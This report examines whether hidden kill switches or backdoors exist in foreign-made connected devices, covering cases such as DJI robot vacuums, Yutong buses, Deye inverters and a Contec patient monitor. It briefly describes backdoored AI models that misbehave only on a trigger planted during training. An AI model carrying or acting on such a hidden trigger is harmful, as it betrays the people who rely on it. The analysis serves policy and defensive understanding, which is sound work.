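# Hidden hostile capabilities in foreign-made AI devices and AI models

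## What a dormant hostile capability is and what would prove one

A dormant hostile capability is a function in a device or piece of software that would let someone else harm the owner, but that nobody has yet used to do so. It might disable a machine or use its camera to spy on the owner. Governments worry about such functions in foreign products, and some now keep those products off the market. The main US tool is the Covered List, to which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adds equipment that security agencies judge an unacceptable risk. The FCC then refuses to authorise new models, which cannot be sold in the United States without its authorisation. Since December 2025, the FCC has added foreign-made drones, household routers, mobile robots and power inverters, which convert a solar panel's current into the kind the grid uses.

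How well the public evidence supports the worry about hidden hostile capabilities depends a good deal on what people mean by it. Officials and journalists often use "backdoor", "kill switch" and "remote access" almost interchangeably, but a device can have one without the others.

### Where a hidden function could sit

In 2025 the Chinese drone maker DJI released a robot vacuum cleaner, the Romo, with obstacle-detection imaging and a fisheye camera system from its aircraft, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026). It also has a microphone and connects to DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum exchanged data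 with the servers and extracted the security token that proved the machine was his. The servers also accepted that token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw up floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem to the news site The Verge instead of exploiting it.

Nothing in the episode suggests that DJI had hidden anything. Someone who did want to hide a function in such a machine would have four places to put it, and the US rules name nearly all of them. *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*, by the law firm White & Case, reproduces the rules' definition of a covered robot, which has a sensor, a network connection and software that runs on the machine or remotely. The definition expressly counts firmware and AI model weights as software.

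The chips are the hardest part to inspect. Modern chips hold billions of components, and no test protocol will reliably expose a subtle hidden behaviour among them, according to *Kill switches*, a feature in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor that draws on interviews with several of the university's researchers.

Firmware is the software inside the device that runs its motors, camera and radio. Analysts have better tools for inspecting software than for inspecting chips, as *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) notes. But a backdoor planted in firmware could compromise millions of devices, according to *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automated searches for backdoors. The maker can also change firmware after sale through over-the-air updates, which are sent to the device across a network, so an inspection covers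 only the version the inspector had.

A vacuum that recognises a chair leg probably uses an AI model to do so. The model's weights, which are numbers set by training, determine how it behaves. Someone who controls the training could teach the model to misbehave only when it meets a particular input, called the trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a neural-network backdoor in roughly this way.

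That leaves the maker's cloud service. A function there requires no change to the vacuum, so an inspector who took the machine apart would find nothing odd. The Romo's problem was in the cloud service. The robots behaved normally, but the servers gave the wrong person access to them.

### Flaws, switches and backdoors

The Romo had a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should not allow, whether or not anybody put it there on purpose. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), describes the flaw as an authentication failure that DJI then fixed.

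*Maker's remote access* is the manufacturer's ability to update, monitor or configure a device after sale. A vacuum company uses it, for example, to send better navigation software to machines already in people's homes. Savio Sciancalepore, who studies connected devices at Eindhoven, told Cursor that this access is dual-use because a maker can send either a patch that closes a security hole or a message that makes the device disable itself. US policy faces the same difficulty. The security agencies' finding on robots lists insecure over-the-air updates among the dangers, but owners need the patches, and on the day the FCC banned new foreign models it also issued a waiver letting robots it had already authorised receive updates until at least January 2029. Cooley (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, describes both the finding and the waiver.

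A *kill switch* is any function that lets someone disable a device remotely, and it need not be secret. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes one in an iLife A11 vacuum. The owner noticed the machine sending usage data to its manufacturer and blocked the traffic. The vacuum soon would not start, and he traced the failure to a remote command from the manufacturer. No government appears to have been involved. The term is easy to use loosely. For example, Cursor reports kill switches in Chinese-made Yutong buses, then explains that the manufacturer can disable the buses with a software update. Many manufacturers have that power through their update channels, whether or not anyone built a switch.

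A *backdoor* is a means of access, or a hidden function, that someone deliberately put into a system and concealed from its owner. One D-Link router, for instance, skipped its password check for any request that carried a particular secret phrase. Official definitions differ on whether a backdoor has to be intentional. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, which would cover a test port that an engineer forgot to close. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised Congress, defined it in 2020 as "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. People who agree on all the facts about the forgotten port can therefore disagree about whether it is a backdoor.

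The strict sense is the more useful one, and Thomas and Francillon define it precisely in *Backdoors*. They model a system as a set of states and the transitions between them, and compare several versions of that model, including what the developer believes the system does, what it really does, and what the user expects. A backdoor is in the developer's version and the real system but missing from the user's version. An accidental vulnerability is only in the real system, because neither the developer nor the user knew about it. Ordinary privileged access, such as a documented administrator account, is in all of them. Proving a backdoor is difficult because an analyst can take the device apart and read the manual, but can't directly observe what the developer believed.

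*Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) offers a more practical test that is also strict. A backdoor must work against the purposes the maker disclosed, run without the owner's consent, and be controlled by someone the owner does not know about. An update service that does what the maker promised is not a backdoor, and if criminals break into it, Zdziarski calls it a compromised mechanism instead. The Romo meets at most the last condition. A stranger did get control, but the owners had agreed to a cloud-connected vacuum, and there is no sign that DJI designed it to admit strangers.

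*Pre-positioning* means gaining access to a system in advance and keeping that access unused for a later attack. The attacker can get in through a vulnerability, a backdoor or the maker's own access. The pagers that exploded across Lebanon on 17 September 2024 are a physical example. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reportedly put small explosive charges in about five thousand of them before they reached the militant group Hezbollah, and the charges stayed inactive until a coded message set them off.

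### Capability, access and intent

An accusation against a product usually combines three claims: what the device could do if commanded (capability), who can command it (access), and what those people want (intent). One can easily be present without the others. The Romo vacuum cleaner could see, hear, map and move. DJI had access to it by design, and Azdoufal had access for a while by accident. He wanted to drive it with a game controller. If a burglar or an intelligence officer had been in his place, every technical fact about the machine would have been the same.

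Storing data in the United States also does not necessarily prevent access from abroad. DJI says it keeps the data on US servers, but TechSpot points out that Azdoufal got in from Spain, and that anyone with the right credentials, perhaps including a maker's own employees, could see a great deal of customers' private lives.

Engineers can examine capability and access in a laboratory, but they mostly cannot determine intent. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking at the code's change history, where one exists, or comparing successive versions of the software and asking whether there was any legitimate reason for a change. They concede that such methods depend on human judgement and fall short of concrete proof. A company with no hostile plans at the time of sale may also form them later, or a government may impose them, and the update channel will still be open. So a device could become dangerous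 without ever having contained a hidden function, and this possibility is a large part of the case for restrictions.

### Five steps of evidence

Public claims about a product tend to amount to one of five statements, in rising order of strength:

1. Access exists: someone other than the owner can read data from the device or send it commands.
2. A function was undisclosed: the device can do something that the maker's documents and settings leave out.
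3. It was deliberate: somebody put the function there on purpose.
4. It serves a state: a government commissioned it, or can use it through whoever controls it.
5. It has been used: someone has actually spied on owners or disrupted their equipment with it.

Access is easy to prove because nearly every connected product allows some. Sciancalepore told Cursor that people who want no risk from kill switches should use nothing that connects to the internet. To show that a function was undisclosed, an investigator has to compare what the device does with what the maker told buyers.

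An undisclosed function may still be an oversight. Manufacturers often explain a discovery as leftover debugging code, and sometimes they are right. The code-hosting company GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that 17 per cent of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned plainly malicious behaviour, such as attempted backdoors. Those advisories covered open-source software packages, so the figure does not transfer to routers or robots, but it is a reason not to assume that every flaw is deliberate. The report also notes that a good backdoor can look just like a normal programming mistake, so a failure to prove intent does not show that there was none.

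Even if an investigator establishes that someone added a function on purpose, it may not have been the manufacturer. Thomas and Francillon describe device makers who shipped third-party software without knowing that it contained a backdoor, and a modern product can contain hundreds of parts from suppliers who have suppliers of their own. A government may not be involved either. The iLife command was deliberate, but as far as anyone has shown, it served a company's interest in its customers' data. Connecting a function with a state takes other evidence, such as orders, payments, testimony or intercepted communications, and intelligence agencies seldom publish theirs.

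A lack of use is hard to interpret. A state that had pre-positioned itself in a foreign power grid would leave its access alone until it had a reason to act, so years without use are consistent with both innocent and hostile explanations. Use doesn't settle the question either. In the iLife vacuum case, a deliberately built function was used without any state involvement, and when outsiders exploit a flaw, their success doesn't show whether the maker planned it.

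The US finding on robots combines evidence from different steps. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the three incidents the finding cites. One is a flaw from early 2026 that opened thousands of home robots to strangers, which matches the Romo, a robot that TechSpot notes is not available in the United States. Another is an exploit, publicly linked to robots from the Chinese company Unitree, that let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby. Both show access, but only the third incident, a report of a backdoor in four-legged robots, raises the question of whether someone installed a capability and hid it. That question remains open because the backdoor is described only as "potentially pre-installed". K&L Gates' summary mentions no state that used any of these openings.

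### Why spying and sabotage need separate evidence

Spying requires that a device collect useful data and that the data reach someone who wants it. Sabotage requires someone who can send a command that changes what the device does. Hackers who demonstrated an attack on an internet-connected Jeep could have done either, and Cursor uses the case to distinguish requests for information from commands. Asking the car for its position does not change how it operates, but a command to lock the brakes does.

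The two also leave different traces. Sending data out produces network traffic that an attentive owner may notice, as the iLife's owner did. A dormant shutdown function might send nothing until it is activated. Proving that a device has one capability therefore does not prove that it has the other. For example, a camera may send data to a server in China even if no one there can switch it off.

The possible harm also depends on the product. A robot vacuum can observe the inside of a home, but disabling it would only be a nuisance. An inverter collects little information about a household, but Cooley cites an estimate that more than 46 gigawatts of power on the American grid depend on inverters, and someone who could switch off enough of them at once might do real damage.

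When the FCC (2024) considered a security label for connected household products, it asked separately about hidden vulnerabilities from high-risk countries, data that passes through such countries, and remote control from servers there. The determinations that the FCC (2026) published with its listing of robots and inverters combine these issues. In the robot determination, one sentence describes hostile actors using the data that robots collect "to surveil Americans" or "to remotely commandeer the robots". Data would plainly help with surveillance, but it is harder to see how data alone would let anyone take over a robot. That would require a way to issue commands, which needs separate proof.

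### The products in question

The oldest US listings, from March 2021, cover the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and the radio and surveillance camera makers Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Newer listings cover types of product rather than particular companies, starting with drones in December 2025, followed by routers in March 2026 and inverters and mobile robots in July 2026. The robot rule covers vacuums and lawnmowers if the machine and its dock together weigh more than 4.4 pounds. AI models raise the same worry, whether they control a machine or run on their own.

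For the newer categories, the ban depends on where a product comes from, regardless of the firm's nationality. White & Case explains that the ban covers an American company's robot if the company builds it abroad, while a foreign company can avoid the ban by manufacturing in the United States with enough American components. A rule based on origin cannot rest on finding a hostile capability in any one machine.

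Most of the public dispute is about China. Industry observers told The Robot Report that the robot rule targets China, which has shipped 80 to 90 per cent of the world's humanoid robots so far. The leading robot vacuum brands, Roborock, Ecovacs and Dreame, are also Chinese, according to Consumer Reports. Some of the imbalance may come from where people look. Cursor notes that other countries also build kill switches, but most publications about them concern China. When the magazine asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD about European products, the service replied that it does not investigate products from any country for kill switches.

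## Remote control that manufacturers already hold

A company could usually disable its customers' machines through its ordinary update channel, so it would seldom need to hide anything inside them.

### How an update reaches a device

Suppose a maker of solar inverters discovers that one of its models overheats. Its engineers write corrected firmware and then have to install it on inverters in a few hundred thousand homes, without giving anyone else a way to install firmware. The usual solution is a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps the signing key secret and puts the public key into every inverter at the factory.

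Before release, the maker calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware, which is a short string of characters, and signs it with the signing key. The inverter checks the maker's server from time to time and downloads any new version along with its signature. It then calculates the fingerprint itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone has changed even one character of the file along the way, or signed it with another key, the check fails and the inverter discards the file. Otherwise it installs the new version and restarts.

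A valid signature proves that the file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the software does. The inverter would install a signed update that shuts it down just as it would install one that stops it overheating, so it could pass inspection one day and be disabled the next. Often the maker wouldn't need an update, because many devices also accept commands from its servers to change a setting or switch off.

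The manufacturer may not be the only one able to control a device remotely. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, a report by the Norwegian transport operator Ruter on its 2025 test, mentions vulnerabilities that experts found in a Chinese update platform. The bus maker Yutong was one of the platform's clients, and the provider has since fixed the flaws. Anyone who stole a signing key could also pass as the manufacturer, and some devices can be compromised without one. *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security*, by the security company Trend Micro, covers five gateways that connect home solar systems to the internet and marks one of them for insecure firmware updates.

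### The buses in the mine

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, has more than 100 Yutong buses, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). EVMagz reports that Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL in the summer of 2025. The testers drove both underground, where the rock blocked outside signals, to find out whether the buses could spy on people and whether anyone could interfere with them remotely.

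The results were reassuring about spying, because the buses' cameras had no internet connection, but less so about interference. The Yutong had a Romanian SIM card, and the manufacturer could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL could not receive over-the-air updates, and Ruter called that bus "not that interesting".

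Some of the coverage went further. OECD's *Security Flaw in Chinese-Made Electric Buses Raises Remote Control Risks in Norway* (2025) lists a German headline saying that China could remotely steer and stop 850 Norwegian buses, and classes the matter as an incident that caused direct harm. Ruter said that nobody could drive the buses remotely. Movia, Denmark's largest transport company, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings had said neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus. Ruter did not report an actual shutdown. The test established access, and Ruter inferred that a shutdown was possible.

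Yutong called that inference wrong. According to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, the company said that remote interference was "technically impossible" because no physical connection links the update system to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates need the operator's explicit approval and cover only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The point about brakes doesn't answer Ruter's concern, because a bus that loses its power supply will stop whether or not anyone can reach its brakes. The disagreement is over whether the update channel can affect the battery and power controls, and Ruter's public summary has too little technical detail for an outsider to settle it.

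The test is also a poor comparison of Chinese and European buses, because one vehicle was new and the other was three years old. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro takes over-the-air updates too. The Norwegian advisers said the problem affected all vehicles with this kind of electronics.

Other governments and operators then looked at their own fleets. Britain opened an investigation on 10 November 2025 and closed it on 3 January 2026. It agreed that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible, found no evidence that anyone had done it, and let purchases continue, according to RSIS. England has about 600 Yutong buses, roughly 2 per cent of the total. Mechanics install their software in workshops, according to government correspondence summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026). The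 British dealer, Pelican, had already said that updates required a visit to the vehicle, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). These statements are compatible with the finding that the buses could be disabled remotely, since a bus may have a live connection that its maker doesn't use for updates.

Denmark had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them from Yutong. According to a City of Copenhagen document, the national civil-protection agency rated the threat of cyber-espionage against transport as very high but knew of no specific threat of spying through Chinese buses. In September 2026 Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others and gave Yutong full marks for its documented update procedures. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents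 and tested no buses, as EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* explains, so the result mostly reflects paperwork. Later that month Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads could still be disabled over the internet, and that Movia planned to tighten security.

Singapore's transport authority said its twenty Yutong buses had no over-the-air capability, and has since awarded a Yutong consortium a contract for 100 more. Norway has not banned the buses either. Its transport ministry has proposed procurement guidance that covers suppliers' security ties, along with a possible security exemption from the rule that new buses must be emission-free. *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026) reports that Ruter has put off its own zero-emission target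 by three years because of bad roads, which may give it more time to choose European buses.

### The inverters that stopped

The Norwegian dispute concerns what a manufacturer might do. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed an instruction to contact the dealer.

Deye told the German technology site heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that "a few inverters" showed the message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check their own authorisation and automatically display the warning if the check fails. It described this as a safety measure. Deye's contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States without UL certification, the American product-safety mark.

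BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German technology blog, describes a commercial dispute instead. Deye builds inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which has had exclusive US rights since 2018, but other firms had been selling Deye's own-brand machines there. On this account, the shutdown protected Sol-Ark's territory. Two rival suppliers, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), noted that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which fits the commercial explanation better than the safety one. Sol-Ark told heise online that it had done nothing wrong and had no control over Deye's actions. It offered the affected households replacement inverters at a reduced price. Both explanations could be true, since a rule against uncertified imports also keeps out a distributor's competitors.

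Deye's claim that the problem was confined to the United States is harder to accept. BornCity describes an on-screen message that also named Britain and Pakistan, and relays reports of inverters that stopped working in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. A commenter on the blog said their house in Costa Rica had no power or water for sixteen days before Deye supplied an unlocking code. These are users' reports, and none of the accounts gives the total number of inverters affected.

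It is also unclear whether the check relied on Deye's servers. BornCity understood that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that it did. The effect on a household is much the same whether an employee in China disabled its inverter or a program written by Deye did so automatically. Deye says it built the mechanism on purpose. The contracts it cites bind distributors, and a homeowner who bought from a reseller would probably never have seen them. The case therefore comes close to meeting every step of evidence except the link to a state, for which nobody has produced any sign. Deye (2025) has since stated in its warranty terms that it will not support hybrid inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico.

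### The tractors from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The report relies largely on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, who also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

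Accounts differ over who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, credits the dealership, Agrotek, while The Drive notes that the reports do not identify anyone. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen, wrote on Facebook that they had been locked remotely, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). Who locked them matters because an owner's protection from the manufacturer is quite different if the dealer controls the lock than if only the manufacturer does.

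### What manufacturers say in reply

The tractors show most clearly why remote shutdown is useful. DW reports that many manufacturers now fit software that can disable stolen vehicles, and that insurers recommend satellite tracking. Remote control is also useful for solar power. A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, so someone may need to turn solar output down on a bright day when demand is low.

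Makers outside China have the same power. "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch," Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council says in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). Podewils represents European manufacturers, who would gain from restrictions on Chinese ones, so the admission carries some weight. Trend Micro flagged remote shutdown or configuration as an issue in three of the five gateways it examined, all from brands based outside China.

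This defence is a reason for a device to have an off switch, but not for the manufacturer to control it. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD told Cursor that automatic emergency braking is an example of a built-in safety intervention, but a car can brake for a pedestrian without a command from its manufacturer. A grid operator could control the switch for solar panels, and a dealer or owner could control the one for a tractor.

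The number of machines that one party can control remotely also matters. A handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, according to DW. Podewils estimates that major disruption would take roughly 10 gigawatts, while experts in a 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral said 3 to 4 gigawatts. DW knows of no case in which anyone has used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

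### When a government gives the order

Suppose a bus maker's contract says plainly that it can immobilise a bus for safety reasons, and years later its government orders it to immobilise all its buses. Was the function hostile from the beginning?

Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, this is clearly not a backdoor, because the owner knew about the function and the order adds nothing to the code. The answer is less clear under Zdziarski's test, which also considers purpose, consent and control. The owner agreed to a safety switch, but a party the owner never dealt with is now directing its use for a different purpose. This resembles the case where criminals compromise the mechanism, except that the maker itself has allowed the access.

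A shutdown is hostile when it is aimed against the owner, and a government order alone does not make it hostile. Regulators order recalls, and a grid authority might order solar farms offline to prevent a blackout. If Ukraine's government had asked for the lock on the stolen harvesters, the dealer would presumably have welcomed it.

The function itself is neutral, though its use may be hostile. A transport company that will keep its buses for a decade or more therefore has to ask who could give the manufacturer orders and whether the manufacturer could refuse. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, as the Reuters report notes. This reasoning arguably makes every connected product suspect, which BornCity more or less accepts. It told a reader who blamed China that the same risk applies to Russia and the United States. Manufacturers have much the same technical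 access everywhere, but laws and intent differ.

Disclosure still helps, because an owner who knows about a switch can bargain over it or block it. But it doesn't prevent other people from using the switch. In India, a phone app from a Shenzhen company openly lets users turn off the output of Bluetooth batteries, according to Outlook Business' *Rickshaws Remotely Switched Off* (2026). The government began examining the app after videos showed electric rickshaws being switched off remotely. Bluetooth has a short range, so whoever did it was more likely somebody nearby than the manufacturer.

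### What owners can do

*Local control* means that the owner can run the device without the maker's servers. If BornCity is right about the offline inverters, disconnecting a Deye inverter from the internet would have kept it running. But disconnecting also means giving up security patches and remote diagnostics, and it would not stop a check that runs entirely inside the device.

Some buyers instead have a company closer to home manage their devices. Sol-Ark says it manages its inverters through its own platform and keeps customers' data in the United States. However, Trend Micro listed data from a Sol-Ark communication dongle as going to Alibaba's cloud in China. BornCity notes that even if the platform works as promised, Sol-Ark could probably shut the inverters down.

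*Update approval* lets the owner reject updates, and Yutong says its operators can do this. But an operator who approves a signed file still has to trust its contents. Refusing updates leaves known flaws unfixed, and the maker may have written the software that handles approval. Ruter plans to hold back incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. That helps only if its engineers can read the files and recognise a harmful change. A bus could also be built to require both the maker's and the operator's signatures, but the operator would then be signing software it had not written.

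*Network separation* puts a barrier between the device and the outside world. Deye left a safety relay required by German rules out of some small inverters, then used firmware updates to force customers to fit an external one. Some German owners blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers. The next update apparently came from other addresses, and inverters without the relay stopped feeding in power, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*. A stricter barrier would block everything except approved traffic, and electricity companies commonly use firewalls to stop inverters communicating directly with China. Even these barriers would fail if a device had an undocumented radio.

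Ruter's buses are easier to isolate because their systems are largely separate and there is only one route to the critical functions. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that removing the SIM card would not solve the problem, although some people concluded that it would be enough. Tjomsland worked on the project that tested the buses. The chips are so hard to inspect that no one can be certain they contain no other hidden switch.

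Singapore allows software changes only by authorised staff using a cable. This would make it much harder to disable a whole fleet at once from abroad, although the staff may still be installing the manufacturer's software. The transport company Transdev says it has agreed with Yutong that its Dutch buses may not contain kill switches, and is checking them. Such a contract lets Transdev sue Yutong, but only after it has discovered a breach.

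Ruter's experts compare today's buses to a car from 2016. They expect isolation to get harder as driver assistance and autonomy tie the vehicles' systems more closely together, and they want security requirements in place before that happens.

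## Telling a deliberate backdoor from a security flaw

Bus and inverter makers seldom deny having an update channel, since such channels are well known. It is harder to tell a backdoor from a flaw when someone takes a product apart and finds a function that the maker never mentioned.

### Why the code may not settle it

In November 2003 somebody slipped two lines into a copy of the source code of Linux, an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. One line looked like a common typing mistake because it set a value where a programmer would normally compare two. It would have let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. The developers concluded that it was an attack because the main record of edits had no matching entry, so somebody must have added the lines another way.

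A missing password check looks the same whether an engineer forgot it or was bribed to remove it, so evidence of intent tends to come from the context around the code.

One sign of a deliberate backdoor is that somebody took trouble to hide the function. Another is that the function depends on an elaborate condition with no legitimate purpose, which a programmer is unlikely to write by accident. An investigator can also check the function against the manuals and contracts, and see how the maker responds when told about it. The maker's response is probably the weakest sign, since a company embarrassed by a mistake and a guilty one may both deny the problem and then quietly fix it.

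### The patient monitor that called a university

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made patient monitor that shows heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. On 30 January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned hospitals that the monitor contained a backdoor.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function in all three versions of the patient monitor's firmware that the agency examined after an outside researcher sent it some odd network traffic. The function contacted a fixed internet address, copied whatever files it found there over the monitor's own, and let the monitor run them. The address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to Contec or any hospital. The monitor also sent patient data to that address, and when CISA's team connected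 one to a simulated network and invented a patient, the monitor began streaming the patient's readings at startup.

CISA judged it "very unlikely" that Contec's function was just an update feature. A proper update system checks that files are genuine and keeps track of versions. This function did neither, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. Makers also usually give their update servers a registered name, but Contec's function used only a numerical address, which CISA said would provide some deniability if the function was a backdoor.

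That is a reasonable case for concealment, but the text makes a weaker claim than its title. CISA's team found "what resembles a reverse backdoor" and saw the monitors try to connect to the university, but never saw a connection succeed.

Claroty, a security company, bought one of the monitors, removed its memory chip and analysed the firmware. It also found the address in the manual. According to Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, Contec tells hospitals to assign that address to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital does so, the patient data should stay inside the building. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting.

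By this account, Contec should have used an address from the ranges that internet standards reserve for private networks, but it picked one that already belonged to somebody else. If a hospital set up its network differently, its monitors could send patient data towards the address's real owner. Claroty called the design very dangerous but "most likely not a hidden backdoor", and found no server offering files at the address.

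The two analyses mostly agree about the code but differ over whether the function was hidden. The manual is the best evidence on that question. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines a backdoor as hidden functionality "that device users are not told about". That definition fits this case poorly, because Contec published the address. Claroty goes a little too far when it says that this demonstrates a lack of malicious intent, because an attacker could publish an address as cover. But that would be an odd plan, because it would fail whenever a hospital followed the instructions.

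CISA's revised advisory of 25 February, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, keeps the label "hidden functionality (backdoor)" but adds that the function runs when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. That sounds much more like an update feature than the first account did. But the function also overrides the monitor's network settings and switches on a disabled connection, which is careless at best.

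Contec did not respond to questions, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*. Contec had sent CISA two trial patches in late 2024, and CISA found the function still present in the second. A patch announced in July 2025 removed the monitor's networking. The FDA had inspected the factory in June 2025, and the resulting warning letter, FDA's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), faults the company's paperwork and testing. For example, Contec had closed a corrective case in March 2025, although the cybersecurity plan meant to prevent a repeat took effect only in June. The FDA moved to block imports of Contec's devices but alleged no backdoor. The letter is consistent with carelessness, but an inspection of quality records would be unlikely to uncover a deliberate backdoor.

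The evidence establishes access, but whether the function was undisclosed is open to dispute, and there is no public evidence that it served a state. The FDA knew of no incidents or injuries, and CISA knew of no public exploitation. Officials have nevertheless continued to rely on the first claim. Florida's attorney general sued Contec and a reseller in June 2025, citing reports that the monitors send patient information to a Chinese address, according to WUSF's *Florida's AG sues Chinese maker of patient monitors, alleging cybersecurity risks* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, asked the FDA and CISA to review older Chinese-made medical devices. His letter (Cotton, 2026) relies on the January 2025 warnings and does not mention Claroty's analysis.

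### Undocumented commands in a cheap chip

The ESP32, a chip made by the Chinese company Espressif, gives household gadgets Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It sells for about €2, and Espressif had sold a billion by 2023. In March 2025 the security company Tarlogic announced that it had found hidden functionality in the chip that attackers could use as a backdoor to infect phones, smart locks and medical equipment. The announcement was broader than the finding, which was 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read or change the chip's memory (Paganini, 2025, *Undocumented hidden feature found in Espressif ESP32 microchip*).

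Nobody can send the undocumented commands over Bluetooth or the internet unless some other flaw lets them in first. Bluetooth software has a lower layer that runs the radio and an upper layer that handles pairing and encryption and sends commands to the lower one. On an ESP32, both layers normally run on the same chip. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, argues that any program able to send the undocumented commands is already running on the chip with full privileges, so it could read the memory without them. Jain works on product security at Espressif, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

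The one exception is products that use the ESP32 only as a radio for a separate processor, which sends it commands over a wire. An attacker who controlled that processor or had access to the wiring could use the hidden commands to alter the chip. Jain describes this arrangement as uncommon.

Security researcher Xeno Kovah objected that Bluetooth chips from many manufacturers have private commands like Espressif's. According to Hackaday (2025), Kovah argued that if Espressif's commands are a security risk, so are those in millions of chips from Texas Instruments and Broadcom. A Hackaday reader added that the commands are no use to an attacker who doesn't already have access to the device.

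Tarlogic soon withdrew the word "backdoor" and called the commands a "hidden feature". According to Elektroda, the claim of a backdoor had appeared only in the press release, not in the researchers' slides. Tarlogic still said that the commands could help someone in the supply chain hide a real backdoor in the chip. That is a fair concern, but it is about what a future attacker might add.

Espressif (2025) replied on 10 March that these were debugging commands for developers and promised to remove them. Its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) reports that by May the company had disabled them in updated software and documented its other private commands.

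The commands were undocumented, and Espressif's engineers wrote them on purpose, which satisfies the second and third steps of evidence but not the first, because the commands on their own give no outsider access. A product can therefore contain a deliberate, undisclosed function that is nearly harmless. Public records don't make it easy to tell such a function from a harmful one. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the chip's entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, classes the problem as "Hidden Functionality", and the Contec monitor has the same classification.

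### The tunnel in the robot dog

When US security agencies restricted foreign robots, they cited a report of a "potentially pre-installed" backdoor. That report was probably about the Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The Go1 starts at about $2,700, and the US Marine Corps tested one with a machine gun in 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

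In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an analysis of their own Go1 robots. Whenever a robot booted, it started CloudSail, a commercial remote-access service that created a tunnel from the internet to the robot through the owner's network defences. Anyone with the right key could control the robot and reach other machines on the same network. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal disclosure by AHA!, a hackers' group that issues vulnerability records, notes that the robot's documentation did not mention the tunnel and that owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

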